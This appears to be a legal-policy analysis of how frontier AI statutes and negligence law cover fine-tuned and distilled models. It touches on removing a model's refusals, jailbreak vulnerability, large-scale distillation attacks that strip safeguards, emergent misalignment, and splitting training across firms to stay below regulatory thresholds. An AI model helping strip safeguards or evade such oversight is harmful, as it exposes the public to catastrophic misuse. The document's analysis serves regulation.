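SB 53's cumulative total includes modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The total is clear when one developer both trains and modifies the model, but the wording can be read two ways when a different company does the fine-tuning.

On an inherited-compute reading, the original training run counts toward a modifier's total no matter who performed it, so anyone who materially fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has trained a frontier model. On an own-compute reading, each company counts only the operations it performed, so a modifier becomes a frontier developer only after using more than 10^26 operations itself. The costs below again assume H100 chips at $2 an hour.

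| Original model | What the modifier adds | Inherited-compute reading | Own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^21 (about $1,400) | Covers the modifier if the change is material | Does not cover the modifier |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 (about $125 million) | Covers the modifier | Does not cover the modifier |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 (about $28 million) | Covers the modifier | Covers neither company |

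Both readings lead to bad results. If modifiers must count the compute used to train the original model, a bank with revenue of $5 billion could become a large frontier developer by spending $1,400 to teach an open frontier model the names of its products. It would then need a safety framework and, in Illinois, a yearly audit. If modifiers count only their own compute, a company could spend $125 million making a published model better at hacking and have no duties under the statute.

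California's wording favours the own-compute reading because it requires that a frontier developer "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that starts from someone else's weights has not used the computing power that produced them. Some summaries, including Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, omit these words, which makes the inherited-compute reading look stronger than it is.

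New York's definition contains the same condition, but Illinois's does not, so a modifier has a weaker defence in Illinois. An Illinois court might still hesitate to treat every company that fine-tunes a large open model as a frontier developer.

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. This requirement binds only companies that are already frontier developers, so it brings no new companies under the law. However, a frontier developer that substantially modified and deployed a rival's open model would apparently have to publish a report on it. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so a duty of care that used the phrase to decide who was responsible would need to define it.

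### Tests based on the effect of a modification

In product liability law, the test is how a modification affects the product, regardless of how much work it took. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies from December 9, 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Unless a product safety rule sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

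Hacker and Holweg argue that companies that substantially modify general-purpose models become manufacturers under the directive. They would then be liable for defects even if they had been careful, but could escape liability for a defect in a part of the product that their changes did not affect.

The condition about the manufacturer's risk assessment would work badly in a duty of care, because an original developer that never thought about fine-tuning could pass responsibility to the modifier, while one that studied it carefully would remain responsible. The statute should instead base the test on what a careful developer would have foreseen.

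American courts often treat substantial modification as a defence for the original manufacturer. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a modification that destroyed a key safety feature, however foreseeable it was. A developer could make much the same argument if someone removed its model's refusals of harmful requests. The court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about a foreseeable modification, but a warning won't stop someone who intends to commit a crime. A New York duty of care should therefore state that original developers must guard against foreseeable modifications.

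Some AI statutes define substantial modification. California's 2024 law on training data, AB 2013, counts an update as a substantial modification if it materially changes a system's functionality or performance. That is too broad for a duty of care, because an update that only improved a model's translations would qualify. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first enacted, had a more suitable test. It treated a company as a developer if it deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A frontier law could replace algorithmic discrimination with catastrophic harm, but it should also cover changes that materially increase an existing risk. A model that already gives some help with making a pathogen can become much more dangerous without posing a new kind of risk.

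A modifier may not be able to tell in advance what its changes will do. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing a model's scores across a range of abilities, or its answers to individual questions, before and after modification. A less demanding method would predict the change from facts about the fine-tuning, such as the compute and data it used. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can reliably bound the change beforehand, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. Hacker and Holweg add that even a small fine-tune can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly.

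A modifier can still test the finished model before releasing it, but the test should measure how much help a malicious user could get from the original and modified models. Removing a model's refusals may make it much more useful to a criminal while leaving its scores for chemistry or programming almost unchanged. The original developer should also keep a copy of the unmodified model. As Hacker and Holweg point out, investigators can then run the same request on both versions to find out whether the modification caused the harm.

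Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what a modification could lead to. A modifier could become a provider under either test. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not normally make the modifier a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might, even though neither involves training.

This combination would suit a duty of care. A modifier would owe the duty from the start of training if it planned to exceed the compute limit. It would also owe the duty if it knew, or should have known from a competent review, that its changes would materially increase the risk of catastrophic harm. A company that spent $50,000 removing a model's refusals would be responsible for the result, but one that spent the same amount training the model on tax law would not.

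### A coding model built on Kimi

Composer 2, released in March 2026 by the coding-tool company Cursor, is an example of heavy training on another developer's model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 but confirmed this only after users spotted references to Kimi. An executive said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the final model's compute. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued the pre-training, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning to train the model as a coding agent.

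In May, Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announced a successor built on the same base. Cursor said it contributed 85% of that model's compute. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Kimi K2 and the further training that produced K2.5 contributed 7.5% each.

These shares allow a rough estimate of the totals. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026):

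6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

If that is 7.5% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 operations. Cursor performed about 3.4 × 10^25 of them, and the base model took about 6 × 10^24.

| Test | Threshold | Figure for Composer 2.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | 2 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Cursor becomes a provider |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | The presumption applies |
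| SB 1047's rule for fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25, on a covered model | 3.4 × 10^25 | No duty, because Kimi K2.5 is not a covered model |
| State laws, own compute | 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 | No coverage |
| State laws, inherited compute | 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | No coverage |

The EU results assume that Composer 2.5 is a general-purpose model. The Commission's April draft listed models that can only write code as an example of those too narrow to qualify, but the final guidelines dropped that example. The presumption of systemic risk uses the higher figure because the Commission includes the compute used to produce any weights that a new model inherits.

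Cursor's percentages might measure cost or chip time rather than operations, and they might include the computing used to generate trial answers in reinforcement learning. Either is unlikely to change the result under the one-third rule, because Cursor's true share would fall below the limit only if the reported share were about 17 times too high.

*Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, in The Decoder, reports that the model performed as well as leading closed models on two programming tests. Yet on these estimates, neither Moonshot nor Cursor would owe any duty for it under the American state laws, however those laws count compute. Under a test based on effect, Cursor would take on the duty if its training made the model materially more useful for something like hacking, which the compute figures cannot show.

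Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. That would be about 4 × 10^26 operations, enough to pass the American threshold without any inherited compute.

### Dividing the work

Companies could avoid each of these tests by splitting a large modification into smaller ones. Suppose an open model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, and four companies then improved it in turn, each adding 30% of the compute already in the version it received. The final model would have taken 1.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the original amount, but no company would have passed the one-third limit. A single company might try the same thing by releasing four successive versions, because the Commission's guidelines do not make clear whether a modifier must add up its own rounds of training.

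A company could use a similar manoeuvre to avoid the state laws. One subsidiary could pre-train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another could add 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. On the own-compute reading, neither subsidiary passes 10^26, although their total does. The affiliate rule doesn't prevent this, because it adds up the companies' revenue and not their compute. The inherited-compute reading would cover the second subsidiary, but it would also cover the bank.

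Tests of effect have the same problem if each company compares its model only with the version it received. Suppose novices complete 20% of the steps in a simulated weapons task with the original model's help. If five companies in turn each raise that figure by 4 percentage points, it reaches 40%, yet each can call its own change insubstantial.

The statute should combine the compute of connected companies, meaning affiliates, contractors working for the same client and companies acting in concert. It should also count successive rounds of modification by one company as a single modification. The Commission already treats training that another company does on a provider's behalf as the provider's own.

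The statute also needs to identify who carried out a modification when several companies were involved. For Composer 2, for example, Moonshot supplied the base model and Cursor did the reinforcement learning on a platform run by Fireworks, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) quotes. In such cases, the Commission considers who controls the weights. For a duty of care, it would be better to start with whoever chose the training data and goals, because a hosting company may know little about either. The host could owe a separate duty to run reasonable checks.

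Adding up the work of unconnected companies is harder, because they may not know what the others did. A statute could measure all changes since the last version that a responsible company tested and reported under the law. In the chain of four companies, the first adds 1.8 × 10^24 operations and stays below the limit of 2 × 10^24. The second brings the total to 4.1 × 10^24, so it takes on the duty and tests the model. The count then restarts from that version, and the fourth company is the next to pass the limit. The same method would work for the weapons task if the statute required comparing each new version with the last tested one.

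This rule could be unfair to a hobbyist who happens to make the last small change before the limit. A minimum contribution of, say, 10^24 operations, or about $1.4 million of computing at the same prices, would prevent that. The minimum should not protect anyone who knew or should have known that their change made the model materially more dangerous, since removing a model's refusals costs far less than $1.4 million.

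Later modifiers would also need a record of the model's history. The statute could require anyone who publishes a modified version to state which model they started from, how much compute has been added since the last tested version, and where to find that version's test results. Cursor's delay in naming Kimi suggests that companies will not always volunteer this information. A modifier that received a model without a record could use the Commission's fallback limits. Whoever left the record out should be responsible for any harm that the missing information would have helped prevent.

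## Covering models distilled from a frontier model

The tests for modifiers apply when one company starts from another's weights. A distiller trains a separate model and never holds those weights, so the tests do not apply to it.

### How distillation works

The distiller sends many questions or tasks to an existing "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. In the classic form of the technique, the student also learns how likely the teacher thought each alternative was. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity, summed over all the possible tokens:

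loss = − Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 25%, the student learns that the second word was also a reasonable choice. Closed services usually reveal few or none of these probabilities. A distiller that has only the text treats each word the teacher wrote as having a probability of 100% and every other word 0%, so the calculation is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) accordingly defined distillation as prompting a model for outputs that can be used to train a different model.

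The teacher can also score the student's answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the student to write answers that score higher. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

A student model with its own weights is not a copy of the teacher model, so it would not have been a derivative under SB 1047. The state laws' cumulative compute totals, which include modifications to "a preceding foundation model", also do not apply to it, because the distiller has not modified the teacher. The EU guidelines do count the teacher's compute.

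The distiller's own compute can be very small. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported involved about 151 million exchanges. Suppose each contained 2,000 tokens, or about 3 × 10^11 in total, and the student used 32 billion parameters for each token, like Kimi K2:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 5.8 × 10^22 operations

At $2 an hour for an H100, one pass through this data would cost about $80,000. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, it would cost about $800,000. The distiller also needs a pre-trained student model but can download an open-weight one.

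### What companies have reported

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. DeepSeek owned R1, so this distillation was authorised. R1's own origins were more controversial. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. OpenAI made similar allegations to US lawmakers in February 2026.

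That month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave higher figures.

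| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
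| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

These request counts don't measure how much a student model learned. According to Anthropic, for example, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The document lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, but GPT-5 came out months after both, so it could have contributed only to later versions. On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

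None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when China's state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers elsewhere also objected to US claims about that model, pointing to a lack of evidence.

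Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its logs. But OpenAI and three government agencies describe much the same pattern, so large-scale extraction has probably taken place. It is much less certain how much this contributed to any particular model.

Anthropic also reports from its own research that distilled models gained abilities useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, and that the teacher's safeguards did not carry over to the student. Anthropic gives no test scores for these findings, but they are plausible because better general reasoning helps with almost any task. If they are right, a coverage clause that doesn't account for distillation would leave out models that have some of a frontier model's dangerous abilities but few of its safeguards.

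### New York's clause and its repeal

The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the compute to train it cost more than $5 million and its teacher had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. The Act defined "knowledge distillation" as any supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

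But the Act's duties applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company that had spent less could therefore train a frontier model without having any duties under the Act.

| Developer | Is the distilled model a frontier model? | Does the developer owe duties for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that spent $150 million on a frontier model, then $8 million distilling it | Yes | Yes |
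| The same laboratory, spending $3 million on the distillation | No | No |
| Independent company that spends $40 million on one distilled model | Yes | No |
| Independent company that spends $40 million on each of three | Yes | Yes, from the third |

The clause therefore applied mainly to leading laboratories that distilled their own models. If each model cost the $5.6 million that DeepSeek published for V3, an independent distiller would have had to train 18 models before the Act applied to it. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. But the Act also excluded that cost, because it counted only the compute for a model's final training run.

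The bill originally had no $5 million floor for distilled models. The version that the New York State Senate received in March 2025 counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, whatever it cost. The $5 million figure was instead part of the test for a large developer, which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that. When legislators moved the figure, they released the leading laboratories from duties over their cheapest distilled models, while the $100 million test still protected independent distillers.

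The amendment that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the clause, as Cooley notes. The bill's findings (New York State Senate, 2026) do not mention distillation or explain the change. In her memorandum on the original Act, Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint concerned the whole bill, though it could apply to the distillation clause.

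The clause most likely disappeared because New York adopted California's text, which never had such a clause. Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53 (City & State New York, 2025), and the amendment repealed the entire original article. Legislators had agreed to the rewrite in December, two months before Anthropic published its first figures. The repeal is weak evidence that legislators had considered distillation and decided the law did not need to cover it.

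The amendment also narrowed incident reporting. Under the original Act, large developers had to report unauthorised use of a frontier model if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This requirement could have covered a large extraction campaign. The amended Act's reporting rule for unauthorised access covers only access to a model's weights that results in death or injury.

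### Writing a better definition

New York's definition depended on facts that a distiller often could not know. Developers rarely reveal how many parameters their closed models have, so a distiller could not be sure that its teacher was "larger", or check whether the teacher's training had passed 10^26 operations. If the teacher had used less compute, training on its outputs would not have counted as distilling a frontier model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had used less. The clause also did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model, because the teacher had to have passed the compute and cost tests itself.

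A drafter could solve most of these problems by applying the clause to the outputs of any model from a covered developer. New York's office must already publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and a distiller could check it before training. The clause should also cover models distilled from covered distilled models.

The statute has to specify how much training on another model's outputs makes a model count as distilled. A percentage of all the training data would be a poor measure, because even a large distillation campaign can supply a small share. The 3 × 10^11 tokens in the example based on Alibaba's campaign equal only about 2% of Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens. An absolute threshold would also be unreliable, because a small amount of carefully chosen data can matter more than a large amount of ordinary conversation. The clause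 should therefore apply only if the distiller deliberately obtained the outputs for training, either from the developer or through a supplier. AI-written text is now common on the web, and a company should not count as a distiller just because it collects web pages in bulk.

"Similar or equivalent capabilities" is also hard to apply. A student model might match its teacher at coding but perform much worse on legal questions. Suppose the teacher completes 60% of the steps in a simulated weapons task, and distillation raises the student from 15% to 45%. Lawyers could dispute whether 45% is similar to 60%, but the 30-point increase is what matters for public safety. The test should therefore be whether the training materially increased the student's ability to help cause a catastrophe, and whether the distiller knew this or should have discovered it through competent testing.

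A test based on dangerous ability would also exclude most models trained on synthetic data. Under Toner's definition, a bank distils a model whenever it trains a small one on a larger model's answers to customers' complaints. New York's cost floor would have excluded the bank's model, but also a cheaply trained student model that had learned to help with hacking. The ability test makes a cost floor unnecessary. The wording should also cover student models that learn from a teacher model's scores, since New York's reference to "supervised learning" arguably left out reinforcement learning.

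It would still be hard to prove that a model was distilled from a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking whether developers use distillation to get around compute thresholds. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to particular companies by comparing internet addresses, account details and other records, partly with help from other firms. Such records can show who requested the outputs, but not which model they helped to train. If a student model calls itself Claude, that is also weak evidence of distillation, because it might have picked up the name from public web pages.

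Purchased data makes it harder to trace a distilled model to its source. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from outside vendors. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers such purchases harder to stop than direct extraction. The original developer's logs would show only who held the conversations, not the buyer. The best evidence is the distiller's own record of its training data, so the statute should require anyone who trains on large quantities of another company's outputs to keep one. If the record was missing and the state had other evidence of extraction, the court could presume that the model had been distilled from the one in question.

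### Authorised distillation

Laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. The same company then controls both models and already has the staff and methods to test them. A duty of care should cover the distilled model whatever it cost to train. A duty that applies to all of a covered developer's risky activities would include it without a special clause.

When a developer permits another company to train a new model on its model's outputs, that company should owe the duty of care for the new model, because it chooses the tasks and decides whether to release the result. The original developer should still have to warn the company about known dangers and take care over which outputs it supplies. If the original developer trains the new model on its own servers, it should also do the testing, as it would for a customer's fine-tuned model.

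The developer of an open-weight teacher cannot see who is distilling it, so the developer has to take any precautions before release. The original RAISE Act required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could use their model to create "another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. That wording left out student models that cost less than $5 million. The March 2025 version referred to "another foundation model", which is the better wording for a duty of care.

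Drafters have good reasons not to restrict permitted distillation further. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a White House memorandum recognises distillation's legitimate role, including in developing open-weight models. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports federal action against large-scale extraction but warns that the current bill could discourage legitimate research.

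### Unauthorised distillation

A company that trains a student model on outputs it extracted without permission should owe the same duty for that model as any other distiller. Otherwise it would be better off than a competitor that had paid for a licence. It may also need to do more testing to meet the standard of reasonable care, since it will not have received the safety information that a licensed customer gets. Collecting a penalty from a company abroad is a separate problem.

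The federal bill that Maldonado discusses, H.R. 8283, would create a public list of those who extract the abilities of closed American models and authorise sanctions against them, according to a summary from the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). Sanctions might deter extraction, but they would not require a distiller to make its model safe.

The original developer is usually the victim of a breach of contract or fraud, but it may still be able to prevent the extraction more cheaply than anyone else. Leading developers have been able to foresee extraction campaigns since at least the disclosures of February 2026. Anthropic checks the identity of suspicious customers, looks for patterns across accounts and summarises Claude's reasoning so that the transcripts are less useful for training. A duty of care should require such precautions in proportion to the danger of the model's abilities.

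One case suggests that safeguards against distillation can work, though they may also shift the problem to someone else. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable after encountering its stronger safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged both models' safeguards to be weaker. A court should therefore compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors, as SB 1047 would have required for safety protocols, and consider the developer's older models as well as its newest.

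The original developer should be liable only if its own carelessness materially contributed to the harm. The original RAISE Act had a useful rule for harm inflicted by another person. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols had to be a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm. But a model can be distilled from several developers' models. The NSA, CISA and FBI list models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among those Moonshot distilled, so each developer could argue, as under SB 1047, that the harm would have happened anyway. The statute should deny that defence to any careless developer whose outputs materially contributed to the harm.

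An overly strict duty to prevent extraction would harm ordinary customers. Developers might monitor everyone's conversations, or cut off researchers who send many similar requests. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. If a developer wrongly suspected an engineer, the engineer could unknowingly rely on an incorrect answer. Courts should not treat that measure as part of reasonable care, especially when a developer can refuse the request or ask the customer to verify their identity.

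## What negligence law requires of developers below the threshold

A developer that falls outside a frontier statute can still face negligence claims. Negligence law has no compute or revenue threshold, so it applies to a student who posts a modified model as well as to the laboratory that trained the original.

### The general duty

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises American common law in works called Restatements. Under its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. California has had a similar rule in its Civil Code since 1872, and its courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of public policy.

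During the debate over SB 1047, the blogger thezvi predicted that if a developer carelessly trained or released a model, open or closed, and a catastrophe followed, the victims would sue under existing law and probably win, perhaps with punitive damages. Parts of this prediction depend on unsettled law.

To judge whether someone was careful, courts consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and how burdensome the precautions were. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A person is careless if they skip a precaution when:

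burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose releasing a model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an epidemic that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500,000. A $200,000 test with an even chance of revealing the danger in time would save $250,000 on average, so a careful developer would run it. If the chance of an epidemic were 1 in 10 million, the same test would save only $2,500, and a developer could reasonably skip it. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody can estimate such probabilities well, but the arithmetic shows why a duty that everyone owes can require almost nothing of most people. For example, a company whose model sorts customers' letters need not take precautions against a catastrophe, because its model can't cause one.

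The standard is also objective. Courts do not usually excuse a defendant for being inexperienced or short of money, though they may expect more from one with special knowledge.

### Where the law is unsettled

The hardest cases for AI developers involve misuse by someone else. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to win it forced another driver off the road and killed him. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the risk. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns argued that manufacturers had marketed and distributed their guns carelessly. New York's highest court found no duty, partly because it feared liability with no clear limit.

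A developer that publishes a model able to help make a pathogen has created a new risk, as the radio station did, but has no contact with the criminal, as the gun manufacturers had none. A New York court might therefore reject a claim that a California court would allow. The developer could also argue that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but that argument is weaker when the release was careless because someone might commit that very crime.

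Negligence law often gives no compensation for purely economic loss, which means lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses lost customers as thousands of households moved away. California's Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence. If hackers used a model to shut down a payment network for a week, shops that lost sales could face the same obstacle in suing its developer, unless a statute expressly covered such losses.

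Courts have also had little opportunity to decide whether a model's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. That ruling does not settle how judges would treat a model that gives someone instructions for a weapon.

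### Three developers with equally dangerous models

Suppose three developers each publish the weights of a model that gives novices the same help with making a pathogen. The table compares a statute that covers only the largest firms with ordinary negligence law, assuming the court recognises a duty in all three cases.

| | Large laboratory | Small company | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it made the model | Trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations | Trained a biology model with 10^24 operations | Spent $500 removing an open model's refusals |
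| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $20 million | None |
| Duty under the limited statute | Yes | No | No |
| Duty under negligence law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Precautions a court might expect | Extensive testing, strong security, a gradual release | Testing by outside biologists, a delayed release | Checking what the altered model will do, or keeping it private |
| Money available for victims | Billions, though possibly too little | Insurance and a few assets | Almost none |

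Being unable to afford the laboratory's tests is a poor excuse for publishing a model, because a hobbyist would lose almost nothing by keeping it private. A laboratory that withheld its model might lose hundreds of millions of dollars and deprive customers of a useful product, so under Hand's formula the case for withholding is stronger against the hobbyist. The hobbyist's better defence is ignorance, since someone who wanted a less prudish chatbot may not have realised that the model could provide information about pathogens. A court would ask what a reasonable person removing the refusals would have realised.

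The practical difference is in enforcement. Someone harmed by the small company or the hobbyist would have a claim but would be unlikely to be paid, and a defendant who cannot pay has less to fear from a lawsuit. The limited statute lets the state act early only against the laboratory, which is also the defendant best able to compensate victims afterwards.

### The case for limiting a statutory duty

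Small developers already owe a duty of care under negligence law, and a legislature can impose a statutory one without the audits and paperwork that account for most of the fixed cost of compliance. That cost is the most familiar reason to exempt small developers. At $2 million a year, it would equal 10% of the small company's revenue and 0.02% of the laboratory's.

Regulators also have limited capacity. As *Trust but Verify* notes, frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. A state office with ten specialists could follow a handful of laboratories closely, but not thousands of modifiers. Limited capacity is a strong argument against making everyone file reports. It matters less for a duty of care, which can apply to everyone without routine state inspection, as it does to drivers.

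Supporters of a limited duty add that the risk is concentrated at the frontier, because new dangerous abilities should usually appear first in the most capable models, which a few companies make. But that concentration may not last long. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, an ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations now will take between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 in a year. A limited duty would then cover the first developer to reach that ability but few of those that followed.

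A universal duty might also burden relatively benign models. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, sees the same risk in drawing the frontier line too broadly. If the duty covered only catastrophic harms, most developers would not have to do anything to comply, though a cautious start-up might still pay a lawyer to confirm this.

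### The case for a universal duty

A statutory duty that applies only above a compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A developer planning a run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations could cut it by just over 2%, lose almost none of the model's ability and avoid the whole regime. If the duty applied on both sides of the threshold, staying below it would only spare the developer the paperwork. Negligence law already applies on both sides, which weakens this incentive, but a developer just below the threshold would still escape civil penalties and early action by the state.

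Defenders of thresholds can reply that a leading laboratory will not give up a much better model to avoid regulation. That is probably true of a laboratory planning a training run of 10^27 operations. But Anthropic has now trained models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26, and a company that efficient can stay below the threshold without giving up much performance.

A universal duty would also cover small specialised models, which Newsom cited when he vetoed SB 1047, and models with weak safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2025 that SB 53's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards matter a great deal if a model has dangerous abilities, but they do not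 prove that it has them.

A universal duty would not help the state find these models, because nobody would have to register a small biology model and the Attorney General might first hear of it after an attack. The duty would be more useful when an employee, a researcher or a rival raised the alarm, because the state could go to court without first proving how much compute the developer had used.

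The arguments for a limit are therefore good reasons to exempt small developers from audits and filings, but not to excuse a small developer that is careless even though it knows its model could help cause a catastrophe.

### Exemptions and savings clauses

A legislature that limits its statute to large firms may intend only to save small ones from paperwork. A small developer could still argue in a later lawsuit that lawmakers had studied the subject and decided that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needed no precautions. Its lawyers might have advised it before release that none were needed. A judge who accepted the argument could dismiss the claim, and a jury might treat the exemption as evidence that the developer had acted reasonably.

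Ordinary legal principles weigh against this argument. Courts do not normally read a statute as abolishing common-law claims unless the legislature has made that clear, and a defendant who has complied with a safety statute can still be negligent. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman had died after falling from a boat and being struck by its propeller. The manufacturer argued that the claim was barred because the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. The US Supreme Court unanimously allowed the state-law claim to proceed, because the Coast Guard's decision not to require guards did not prevent state law from requiring them.

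A savings clause expressly preserves other legal duties and remedies. The boating law in *Sprietsma* had one. SB 1047's clause made the bill's duties cumulative with those under other law and provided that they relieved nobody of existing obligations. SB 53 uses nearly the same words. Victims need that protection under SB 53 because the California Attorney General enforces its civil penalties, and the money does not compensate anyone who is hurt.

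A savings clause preserves only duties that already exist. If New York's courts decided that developers owe no duty to the victims of a third party's crime, a savings clause in a New York statute would have no such duty to preserve, and the legislature would have to create one. The usual wording of these clauses also does not stop a defendant from telling a jury that it is exempt from the statute. A drafter could add that falling below a threshold is not evidence that a developer took reasonable care or that its model was safe.

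California has used similar wording for audits. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, lets the state approve independent verification organisations that assess AI systems. A voluntary audit under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability in a later lawsuit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A duty of care could treat compliance with its own paperwork requirements in the same way.

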